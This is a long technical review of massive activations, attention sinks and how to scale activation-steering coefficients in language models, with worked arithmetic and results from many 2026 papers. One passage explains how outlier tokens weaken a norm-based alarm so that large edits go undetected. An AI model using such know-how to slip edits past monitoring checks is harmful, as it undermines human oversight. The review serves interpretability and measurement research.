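The profile also changes in hybrid models, which replace most attention layers with linear attention. Linear attention saves compute by keeping a fixed-size running summary instead of comparing every pair of tokens. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the spike peaks just before each full-attention layer and mostly disappears between these layers if they are far apart. When they trained small models with a single full-attention layer at different depths, the spike moved with the layer, which is good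 evidence that the spike is related to attention.

### How a feed-forward network can write such large values

The feed-forward networks in Llama and Qwen models compute

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the normalised activation. Each hidden unit takes two dot products with $x$ and multiplies them together. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero.

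Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, the hidden units behind the spike have nearly parallel rows in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. Multiplying the two dot products is then almost the same as squaring one. For a spiking coordinate $k$, the output is approximately

$$\text{FFN}(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta,$$

where $s$ is a unit vector (the trigger direction), $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $x$, and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant that depends on the weights. Squaring makes the network very selective. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with $s$. An activation with a cosine of 0.5 produces an output about 1,000 times as large.

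All the spiking coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they rise together in fixed proportions. The values in Llama-2-7B fit this well. If the two largest belong to one token and the next two to the other, the ratios within the two pairs are 1.69 and 1.68.

The first token reliably meets the trigger because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. Attention returns only the token's own content, multiplied by a fixed matrix, and in trained models this matrix turns almost any token towards $s$. Full stops and line breaks meet the trigger for a different reason. Their embeddings point nearly along the gains of an early normalisation step, which makes their normalised vectors unusually long. Several attention heads then attend mostly to the token itself, so attention changes it in much the same way as it changes a first token.

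### What triggers the spike?

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute this formula's approximation that SiLU leaves its inputs unchanged. They compared the hidden values before and after SiLU for the first token in six models. If the approximation were exact, the cosine between the two and the ratio of their lengths would both be 1. Llama-2-7B comes close, with a cosine of 0.97 and a ratio of 0.81, but QwQ-32B has a cosine of 0.30 and a ratio of 0.12. Only Llama-2-7B appears in both papers, so the result doesn't directly refute the formula for the earlier paper's other models.

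Mao and colleagues argue that a single input coordinate controls the spike. In Llama-3.2-1B it is coordinate 894, which is about 8.8 for the first token, while every other coordinate of that token is below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the network random vectors with the largest value swapped into coordinate 894, the output spiked. It did not spike when they swapped that value into coordinate 0 or 1742. They found such a coordinate in all six models, which come from four families and have between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

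An intervention on coordinate 894 of the first token suggests that this coordinate does not fully explain the spike. When it was overwritten with any value down to −2.5, the token's share of attention in the next layer stayed near 89 per cent. The share fell to about 46 per cent only at −7.5 and below. But other tokens have values around 0 or 1 in this coordinate and do not spike. Either the rest of the first token's input also matters, or the token can attract attention with little or no spike.

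The two accounts are similar when the trigger direction $s$ points almost along one coordinate axis, because $s$ then amounts to a trigger coordinate. The squaring also doesn't depend on the disputed approximation. Mao and colleagues prove that as the value $x_i$ of the chosen coordinate grows, the output approaches $x_i^2$ times a fixed vector. In this limit, SiLU only switches off some of the hidden units.

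Shi and colleagues give a larger role to the normalisation step before the feed-forward network. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's values are concentrated in coordinates with large gains, so its normalised vector is much longer than those of other tokens. Removing this normalisation left a smaller spike, while removing the feed-forward network left raised values that faded in deeper layers. Their explanation is compatible with both other accounts, since a large gain can give a trigger coordinate a high value.

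Shi and colleagues identify a single layer where the spike emerges in each of ten models, but they analyze only Qwen3-4B in detail. They place the start of the spike at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but Mao and colleagues find it in the second layer of a DeepSeek model derived from Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3-8B, Shi and colleagues and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* both place it at layer 7.

### From spike to attention sink

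The next normalisation step removes the spike's overall magnitude but keeps the relative sizes of its coordinates. With gains of 1, RMSNorm turns the larger pair of values in Llama-2-7B into 55.1 and 32.5, and the smaller pair into 55.0 and 32.7. The first token's other coordinates shrink to about 0.004. Two tokens whose norms differ by a factor of three therefore reach the next attention layer as almost the same vector.

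An attention head computes a query from the current token and a key from each token up to and including it. The dot products between the query and the keys determine the attention weights, which add up to 1. The spiked token's nearly constant vector produces a nearly constant key. In many heads, this key matches the queries of ordinary tokens better than other keys do. The spiked token becomes an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning.

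A head can put its attention on a sink when no other token is useful. Sun, Chen and colleagues showed that in Llama-2-7B the sink tokens contribute nearly the same vector to every token that attends to them, so they work like a constant bias term. When they trained a GPT-2 model with such a bias explicitly added to each head, the massive activations disappeared and performance did not change.

### Removing the spikes

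Deleting the spikes from a trained model usually reduces its accuracy severely. Setting four spikes to zero in Llama-2-7B cut average accuracy on five tests from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent, while zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. Fixing the four spikes at their average values over 100 texts left accuracy at 68.94 per cent, so the model depends on the spikes but not on the small differences in them between texts.

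Zeroing the spikes also shrinks the first token's norm from about 3,000 to about 20, so the next normalisation makes the remaining coordinates about 150 times larger than they would otherwise be. This rescaling alone could have caused the damage. Su and colleagues tested this in hybrid models, where zeroing four coordinates of the first token before each full-attention layer lowered mean accuracy over ten tasks from 51.6 to 29.4 per cent. Much of the loss remained when they kept RMSNorm's divisor at its original value, so losing the coordinates does harm even without the rescaling.

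Milder edits can be harmless. When Shi and colleagues zeroed the 10 per cent of the first token's coordinates that had the largest normalisation gains, average accuracy in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B rose from 64.4 to 64.9 per cent. Zeroing the coordinates with the largest values cut accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 80 to 49 per cent. The gain from the milder edit is small and may not generalise, because the same edit, applied without retraining, slightly lowered all five scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

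Models that never learn to depend on large spikes still perform well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the training setup at a time. The table shows perplexity, the share of attention heads with a sink, and the largest activation.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
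|---|---|---|---|
| None (normalisation at sub-layer inputs) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalise sub-layer outputs as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replace normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Add an input-dependent gate to each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Train without weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Train only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

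Attention sinks can evidently form without large activation spikes, and a model with large spikes can have few sinks. The two usually occur together because of the standard model design, but a language model can predict text well without that link.

Results from released models support the finding on gates but fit less well with the one on output normalisation. Qwen3.5 has gated full attention and some of the smallest peaks in the survey by Chen and colleagues. But Gemma-2-27B normalises its sub-layer outputs, and its peak still reaches 157,696. Learned gains rescale the normalised outputs, so a few large gains could restore the spikes.

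### What one outlier does to an average

Suppose the first token in a 100-token prompt has a norm of 1,000 and the other 99 each have a norm of 15. The mean norm is (99 × 15 + 1,000)/100, or about 25, although no token has a norm near 25. The median is 15.

A researcher who wants a relative strength of 0.5 and scales by the mean norm will add a vector of length 12.4. For an ordinary token, this gives a relative strength of 0.83, so a perpendicular edit turns the activation by 40 degrees instead of the intended 27. The same edit turns the first token's activation by less than one degree.

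The few very large norms weaken a norm-based alarm even more. The standard deviation in this example is 98, so a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would be about 319. An edit could make an ordinary activation ten times as long without triggering the alarm.

The error also depends on the prompt's length. With the same norms, the mean is 113.5 for a prompt of 10 tokens and 16 for one of 1,000. Two sets of prompts can therefore appear to differ in norm just because the prompts in one set are shorter.

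Averaging the activations themselves causes a related problem. In a 50-token prompt, a first token of norm 1,000 contributes a vector of length 20 to the average, but in a 100-token prompt it contributes only 10. Subtracting one average from the other, a common way to make a steering vector, leaves a component of length 10 in the first token's direction that is unrelated to the intended concept.

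Researchers take several precautions against outliers in their measurements. Sun, Chen and colleagues define massive activations relative to the median, and Chen and colleagues report the median within the token that has the peak value. Shi and colleagues compare the first token with the average of all the others. Su and colleagues follow the same token through the layers, because the token with the largest value can change from layer to layer. In quantisation, which stores activations with fewer bits, a single extreme value can take up most of the range of a shared scale. Sun, Canziani and colleagues mention scaling each token separately as one remedy.

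None of these papers tests a steering method or an alarm with and without the first token, so the case for excluding it rests on arithmetic. Excluding only the first token is enough for a model like Llama-2-13B. In Llama-2-7B or Mistral 7B, that would leave punctuation marks with very large norms in the average, so a median or a separate scale for each token is safer.

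## How should a steering coefficient be scaled to the layer?

When a steering edit adds a vector of length $a$ at right angles to an activation of norm $r$, the two form the short sides of a right-angled triangle. The angle $\theta$ by which the activation turns therefore depends only on the relative strength, $a/r$:

$$\tan\theta = \frac{a}{r}.$$

Few steering vectors are exactly perpendicular to the activation. When the concept score before the edit is $c$, the added vector has a part of length $ac$ along $h$ and a part of length $a\sqrt{1-c^2}$ across it, which gives

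$$\tan\theta = \frac{(a/r)\sqrt{1-c^2}}{1 + (a/r)\,c}.$$

| Relative strength | Turn if $c = 0$ | Original content left after normalisation if $c = 0$ | Turn if $c = 0.3$ | Turn if $c = -0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 99.5% | 5.3° | 5.6° |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 89.4% | 22.5° | 29.3° |
| 1 | 45.0° | 70.7% | 36.3° | 53.7° |

At a relative strength of 0.1, the activation's original direction hardly affects how far the edit turns it. At a relative strength of 1, an edit perpendicular to the activation shrinks the rest of the next layer's input by 29 per cent. At that strength, an activation that already points partly towards the concept turns 17 degrees less than one that points partly away from it.

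### One coefficient at two depths

The norm in GPT-2 XL grows by a factor of $1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$ between layers 5 and 41, so a vector of fixed length has only about a fifth of the relative strength at layer 41 that it has at layer 5. If its relative strength is 0.5 at layer 5, it is 0.10 at layer 41, and the turn falls from 27 degrees to 6. Reusing a layer 41 coefficient at layer 5 is more destructive, because a relative strength of 0.5 becomes 2.4 and the turn grows to 68 degrees.

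*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with the same coefficients used at each layer of Gemma 2 2B, large coefficients lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test when applied to early layers, while later layers generally did better. The paper attributes this to activation norms growing with depth. That is plausible, but a late edit also has fewer layers left to disrupt, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

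Activation norm is a less convincing explanation in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), where steering broke down at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model. The norm there was about 188, up from about 75 two layers earlier, and the paper concludes that its fixed set of coefficients applied 2.5 times as much force. If the coefficients multiply the norm, the added vector is 2.5 times as long, but its strength relative to the activations is the same at both layers. If the added vector has a fixed length, the larger norm makes the edit weaker. The cause may be that layer 24 is close to the output, at 92 per cent of the way through the network. A few outlier tokens could also have inflated the measured norm.

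### Half the norm in Llama 3.1 8B

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct mention the Eiffel Tower whatever the question. The steering vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. At layer 15 of 32, one dictionary vector clearly responded to the Eiffel Tower. Louapre scaled it to length 1, multiplied it by a coefficient $\alpha$ and added it at every token.

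For each value of $\alpha$, the steered model answered 50 general instructions, with up to 256 tokens per answer. Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, following the instruction and fluency. Louapre combined the grades with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero.

When Louapre steered a model with an Eiffel Tower feature, low coefficients left its behavior normal. At around half the layer's typical norm, the model began to mention the tower, and its fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. At higher coefficients, it stopped mentioning the tower and repeated single letters. The estimate of half is rough because the norm comes from one passage of *Moby-Dick*. Louapre also puts the best coefficient at about twice the feature's highest activation on its training text. That maximum was 4.77, so the best coefficient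 would be about 9.5, or 0.6 of a norm of 15.

The usable range is narrow and depends on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model answered as a large metal structure at $\alpha = 8$ and produced gibberish at 11. When it was asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8 and produced a clear mention of the tower at 11. The activation norm is 15, so these coefficients are relative strengths of 0.53 and 0.73. A perpendicular edit would turn the activation by 28 degrees at the lower strength and 36 at the higher, a difference of only 8 degrees.

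Louapre then tested the best coefficient on 400 instructions and compared the results with those of an unsteered model told to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer. The prompted model scored 1.67 out of 2 and the steered model 0.44. On the separate criteria, the steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Each answer's overall score is the harmonic mean of its three grades, which would be 1.0 for an answer with exactly these averages. The actual average is less than half that, so many answers must have failed completely on at least one criterion. The coefficient was evidently too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

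Clamping sets a feature to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If the feature is at 5 because the model has just mentioned the tower, adding 8 raises it to 13. If later text pushes the feature down to −3, adding 8 raises it only to 5. Clamping to 8 sets it to 8 in both cases. In Louapre's test, clamping helped somewhat, producing more mentions of the tower without lowering the other two grades. AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, had found the opposite for Gemma models, so the result may depend on the model or the concept.

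Lower sampling randomness and a penalty on repeated words also improved fluency. The point at which an edit "breaks" a model therefore depends partly on the decoding settings, which can't be determined by measuring the norm.

### Which length to scale by

The simplest rule is a hand-tuned constant. *Deep Noir* (2026) uses a base factor of 450 for models with about a billion parameters, then searches for a multiplier for each model. The search settled on about 0.2 for Llama and OLMo and about 1.0 for Gemma. Doubling or halving the base factor shifted the best multiplier by about the same ratio and left accuracy unchanged. The choice of base factor therefore doesn't matter, and the right scale still has to be found by a separate search for each model.

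Scaling by the layer's mean norm replaces part of that search with a measurement. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives every steering strength relative to the average norm at the corresponding layer over a large dataset. In one experiment, the model repeatedly chose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. They added emotion vectors at strength 0.5, across a group of middle layers, to the tokens describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point lead means winning about 77 per cent of comparisons.

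Scaling a coefficient to the mean activation norm gives different results depending on which tokens are averaged. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) chose its coefficient ranges from mean norms over all the tokens of six prompts (1,577 for a Qwen model, 772 for a Gemma model and 35 for a Llama model). In the Qwen model, the answer tokens had a mean norm of only about 840. A vector of length 1,000 therefore had a relative strength of 1.19 instead of 0.63, and a perpendicular edit of that size turns the activation by 50 degrees instead of 32. The measured norms confirm the error, since the steered activations were 1.57 times as long as the originals, rather than the 1.18 times expected from the prompt mean.

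Where norms vary a lot, scaling the coefficient to the mean norm gives edits of uneven strength, even if the mean is taken over the right tokens. On an activation whose norm is one standard deviation below the mean, an edit meant to have a strength of 0.5 would have a strength of 0.54 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.06 in Gemma-2-9B-it, given the spreads that Aparin and Gaintseva measured at the last prompt token.

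The remedy is to scale each edit by the norm of the token it acts on. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\hat{v},$$

where $\hat{v}$ has length 1, so $\alpha$ is exactly the relative strength. This let them try the same values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

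The next table shows the relative strength each of these rules gives in a hypothetical model where the mean norm of ordinary tokens equals the layer number, as it roughly does in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Token | Norm | Constant length of 5 | Half the layer's mean norm | Half the token's own norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, layer 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Typical, layer 20 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
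| Short, layer 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| First token, layer 20 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The last row shows a drawback of the per-token rule, which adds a vector of length 500 to the first token. Scaling by a constant or the layer mean would barely change that token's direction. The larger vector could disturb the attention heads that use the first token as a sink, so leaving that token unsteered seems safer.

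*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) measures the steering coefficient in units of the steering vector's own length, not the activation norm. Each vector is the difference between the average activations for emotional and neutral inputs, so a coefficient of 1 moves an activation as far as the two averages lie apart. These differences have lengths of 33 to 59, in layers where the mean activation norm is about 244 to 391. In units of the norm, a coefficient of 1 would produce an edit roughly seven times longer than any difference in the data, and the paper predicts that the output would be gibberish.

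This is a good argument against a relative strength of 1, but a relative strength of 0.14 would avoid the problem just as well. The length of the contrast is instead useful as a natural starting value, because it shows how far the activations move when the concept is present. A researcher who uses it should still report the activation norm, since readers need it to tell how far the edit turns the activation.

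### Small edits at many layers

A June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *calibrating activation vectors using norm*, proposes setting the coefficient to the layer's mean norm divided by the square root of the model's width, and steering at every layer between 40 and 90 per cent of the model's depth. In a model of width 4,096, each edit then has a relative strength of 1/64 and turns the activation by 0.9 degrees.

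The edits add up because the residual stream carries each one forward. Llama 3.1 8B has this width and 32 layers, so the rule covers layers 13 to 28. Take the norm to be the layer number, assume the same steering direction at every layer, and ignore how later layers react. The total length added is

$$\frac{13 + 14 + \dots + 28}{64} = \frac{328}{64} \approx 5.1.$$

At layer 28, where the norm is 28, the sixteen edits together have a relative strength of 0.18 and turn the activation by 10 degrees. This total is less than 0.25, the sum of their individual relative strengths, because the norm keeps growing after the early edits.

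The post reports that steering at this strength improved the safety scores of four instruction-tuned models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and that all four collapsed at three times the strength. In the Llama example, tripling the edits gives a total of 0.55, about where Louapre's single edit began to damage the text. This agreement is encouraging, but the post is weak evidence because it is a short account of unfinished work and reports no comparison with a constant coefficient. It also reports safety results only for harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

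The square root of the width also lacks a good justification. The post derives it from the typical overlap between two random directions, but that doesn't explain why an edit should be as large as a chance overlap. The total depends on the number of layers. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 would get 40 edits of 1/90.5, which sum to 0.44 before any dilution, compared with 0.25 in the example. It would be more direct to choose a total and divide it among the layers.

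If Anthropic's strength of 0.5 applies separately at each of 16 layers, the same sum gives a total relative strength of 5.9 and a turn of 80 degrees. A strength of 0.5 "across" several layers is therefore not comparable with Louapre's 0.5 at a single layer. Papers that steer at several layers should report the number of layers and the strength at each one.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) steers at successive layers because later layers may otherwise compensate for an early edit and bring the network back towards its usual course. It multiplies each layer's vector by the same coefficient, so the relative strength changes as the activation norm grows. However, *First-Order Steering* (2026) found that steering at more layers did not uniformly improve behavioural control. Louapre steered eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers, with coefficients that grew with the layer number, and did only marginally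 better than with a single feature. The eight features may have been redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination.

### How recent papers report steering strength

Raw coefficients remain common. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), an audit of 17 models, describes unnormalised units as the convention. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, defines its coefficient as a plain multiplier of a unit vector at layer 40.

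Steering coefficients can be hard to interpret, even for the researchers who report them. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), steering needed coefficients of 8 to 14 in a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the different lengths of the dictionary vectors in the two sparse autoencoders. But its formula divides each vector by its own length, so that difference cancels and the coefficient is the length of the edit. A difference in activation norms is a more likely cause. Dividing the coefficients by the norms from *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* gives overlapping ranges of 0.23 to 0.40 for Llama and 0.26 to 1.55 for Gemma. This is only a rough check, because the two papers may have used different layers or model versions.

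Using raw units can also produce a false finding. Wu and colleagues steered Qwen3 models of different sizes towards concepts such as Paris, using unscaled difference vectors and a fixed layer and coefficient. The effect rose steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but this doesn't by itself show that larger models are easier to steer, because the vector's length varied irregularly between 0.12 and 0.27 of the activation norm. The same coefficient would turn a perpendicular activation by 7 degrees in one model and 15 in another.

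The trend disappeared when Wu and colleagues scaled by the norm and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts. It also disappeared when they kept the raw units and only switched to a stricter measure of the effect, so the units were one of several causes. Their final estimate still allows for a moderate rise with size.

Like Anthropic's study and the paper by Xenos and colleagues, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) accounts for the norm. It uses ordinary coefficients but reports the relative strength next to them. Some work in 2026 therefore accounts for the norm and some does not, but these are a handful of papers rather than a survey, so we can't tell from them which practice is more common.

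### What scaling leaves unsolved

Relative strength is a good guide to how much an edit disturbs the model. Raj's measurements cover seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or refusing requests, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across 56 steering settings, relative strength had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the damage to the models' ability to predict ordinary text.

The size of the edit is a much poorer predictor of whether it does anything useful. On average, the learned vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length moved it by 0.1. Raj also adjusted random vectors until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the learned ones did, and they still had almost no effect on the target behaviour.

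Changing the steering strength does not fix a poor direction. Xenos and colleagues tested two methods of building steering vectors, both with the same per-token scaling, on examples of which about 90 per cent came from one topic, so that the topic contaminated the concept. The simpler method produced a vector with a cosine of 0.85 to the topic direction, and its score fell by 46 per cent compared with using balanced examples. The other method filters out variation that the concept shares with other concepts, and its score fell by 12 per cent.

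The best strength varies between concepts, and it varies more when the direction is poor. Xenos and colleagues tuned the strength separately for 50 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again at layer 15. With their filtered vectors, 37 of the 50 concepts worked best between 0.5 and 0.7 times the norm, close to Louapre's result. With plain differences of averages, the best values ranged from 0.1 to 1, and 16 concepts ended up at 0.1, which barely counts as steering. For many of these 16, the vector probably never worked and stronger edits only made the text worse. Half the norm is a reasonable place to start a search in this model at this layer, but it isn't a universal value.

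The same relative strength can also have different effects at different layers. Raj applied a relative strength of 0.20 at seven depths and measured how steering one behaviour affected the others. The average change was about 3.6 percentage points at 42 per cent of the model's depth, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other six. The best layers for steering the intended behaviour were 35 to 52 per cent of the way through two Llama models and a Mistral model, but 63 to 70 per cent of the way through Qwen2.5. Wu and colleagues found that the best depth was around 80 per cent in every Qwen3 model they tuned. Their test compares the probabilities of words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", which may favour late layers because an edit there can directly raise a word's probability.

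A carefully tuned direction, layer and strength can still fail on a different kind of prompt. Raj tuned all three on multiple-choice questions and then let the models write freely. Steering could still increase or reduce flattery. For hallucination, a blinded language-model judge rated the unsteered answers 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the steered answers about 2.08 whether the vector was meant to increase hallucination or reduce it.

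## What happens to the output as the steering coefficient grows?

As the steering coefficient rises from zero, the target concept at first becomes more likely, with little damage to the text. Larger coefficients damage the text more, and at very large ones the model gives the same output whatever the prompt. Taimeskhanov et al. (ICML 2026) derive the early part of this sequence from a simplified language model and the final part from the structure of a transformer.

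### A language model with nine tokens

The simplified model's vocabulary is split into non-overlapping groups, each of which is a concept. The paper's example has nine tokens in three groups: lowercase a, b and c; capital A, B and C; and three Greek letters. A context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one group, such as "ABB", but the next token can come from any group. Each token has one probability after any context from its own group and a lower one after any other context.

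The model stores a vector $h$ for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get logits, the scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. It has no layers, attention or normalisation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities exactly match those in the data. The steering vector $v$ is the average $h$ over contexts with the target concept minus the average $h$ over contexts without it.

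Since the logits are linear in $h$, adding $\alpha v$ shifts the logit of token $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, up to a constant that all tokens share. Here $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability after the contexts with the concept, minus its average after the contexts without it. The steered probability is therefore

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}} .$$

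$M$ is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. All three results about the simplified model follow from this formula.

Suppose, for example, that the target concept is lowercase and the contexts without it come from the capitals. Suppose also that a, b and c have probabilities of 50, 30 and 10 per cent after lowercase contexts and 1, 2 and 2 per cent after others, and that the capitals and Greek letters follow the same pattern. Then $M$ is 3.9, 2.7 and 1.6 for a, b and c, −3.9, −2.7 and −1.6 for A, B and C, and zero for the Greek letters. The table shows the prediction after "ABB".

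| Coefficient | a | b | c | All lowercase | All Greek | All capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 16.2% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 44.3% | 11.5% | 44.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 83.2% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 94.7% | 5.1% | 0.2% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

At a coefficient of 1, the model's prediction after "ABB" exactly matches its normal prediction after a lowercase context. At higher coefficients, the model goes beyond anything in its training data and puts nearly all the probability on a single letter.

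### Most tokens rise and then fall

Differentiating the formula gives

$$\frac{d\,p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\big(M(z) - \bar M_\alpha\big),$$

where $\bar M_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ under the steered probabilities. A token becomes more likely as long as its own $M$ is above this average. But steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with high $M$, so the average rises and overtakes one token after another. In the example, c peaks at about 12 per cent near a coefficient of 0.7 and then declines, although it belongs to the target concept. Only a, which has the highest $M$, rises throughout, and only A, which has the lowest, falls throughout.

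Tokens outside the target concept have lower $M$, so their probabilities peak at smaller coefficients. Over some range of coefficients, their probabilities are therefore already falling while those of most target tokens are still rising. Each peak's position depends on the context, which fits Louapre's finding that the usable coefficient differs between prompts.

### The target concept follows an S-shaped curve

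The concept's overall probability is best tracked through its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else. The log-odds rise with $\alpha$ at a rate equal to the average $M$ of the target tokens minus the average $M$ of the others. This rate is always positive and can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest $M$. When the log-odds rise at a roughly steady rate, the probability follows an S-shaped curve. In the example, the probability of lowercase letters rises by 85 percentage points between coefficients of 0 and 1, and by less than 10 between 1 and 2. The rate is not exactly constant, so the curve can be a stretched version of the standard S.

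A concept with neither the highest nor the lowest $M$, like the Greek letters, ends up with a probability of zero. The paper's text describes such a concept as returning to its unsteered value, but the formula and proof give zero.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) arrive at a similar curve by treating steering as a change in the model's prior belief in a concept and examples in the prompt as evidence for it, so the two effects add in log-odds. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with yes-or-no questions about five personas, such as a psychopathic one. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. However, yes-or-no questions are a favourable test because they don't require the model to write coherent text.

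### Prediction loss grows with the square of the coefficient

For small coefficients, the model's prediction loss (its cross-entropy) increases by

$$\Delta \text{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\; \overline{\text{Var}(M)},$$

where the bar stands for an average over contexts and the variance runs over the next tokens that the model considers likely. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss, so the curve is flat at zero and rises on both sides. The variance appears because raising all the plausible next tokens equally changes nothing. Steering costs more when it favours some of them over others.

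If the three kinds of context in the example are equally common, the loss increases by about 0.01 at a coefficient of 0.1 and by 0.04 at 0.2. The probability of a lowercase letter after "ABB" rises from 5 per cent to 8.4 and then 13.8 per cent. Doubling a small coefficient thus roughly doubles the intended effect but quadruples the increase in loss, which is a good reason to keep the coefficient small.

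Taimeskhanov and colleagues credit *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) with earlier measurements that showed both trends, S-shaped for the concept and quadratic for the loss. According to the theory, the quadratic trend holds only when the steering coefficient is near zero.

### The limit for a real transformer

In a real transformer, the residual stream carries the added vector to the end, so the final activation is

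$$h_{\text{final}} = h + \alpha v + R(\alpha),$$

where $h$ is the activation before the edit and $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything the later layers write. Those layers read normalised inputs, which have a bounded size however large $\alpha$ becomes, so their outputs are bounded too. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha v$ therefore outgrows both other terms. After the last normalisation, only the direction of $v$ remains:

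$$\text{Norm}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big) \;\to\; \text{Norm}(v).$$

The result no longer depends on the prompt, so the model predicts the same next-token probabilities after any text. A large negative coefficient has the same effect, with $-v$ in place of $v$. The argument should also hold for OLMo 2, whose sub-layers take the unnormalised residual stream as input, because that model normalises their outputs. The argument applies only at positions where the vector is added, so it covers a whole generated answer only if steering continues at each new token.

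The next table shows how quickly an activation that starts perpendicular to the steering vector approaches this limit. The last column is a rough estimate for an edit at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, where norms are about equal to the layer number. It assumes that the later layers add the same outputs as they would without steering, and that the unsteered final activation is also perpendicular to $v$.

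| Relative strength | Concept score just after the edit | Cosine with the original activation | Concept score at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

At a relative strength of 10, hardly anything specific to the prompt remains. Raising the strength from 3 to 10 adds little to the concept score just after the edit but removes about two thirds of what was left of the original activation.

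This limit also makes a transformer's loss level off as $\alpha$ grows, because the predictions stop changing. In the simplified model, the loss keeps growing in proportion to $\alpha$, because the probability of every token except the ones steering favours most shrinks towards zero.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. The others were three GPT-2 models, two Gemma 3 models, two smaller Qwen3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The twelve concepts included joy, evil, lying, flattery and mathematics. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts that expressed it. Another 500 texts, used for contrast, either expressed the opposite or came from the steered model, given an empty prompt. The researchers added the resulting vector to every token of the prompt at one layer.

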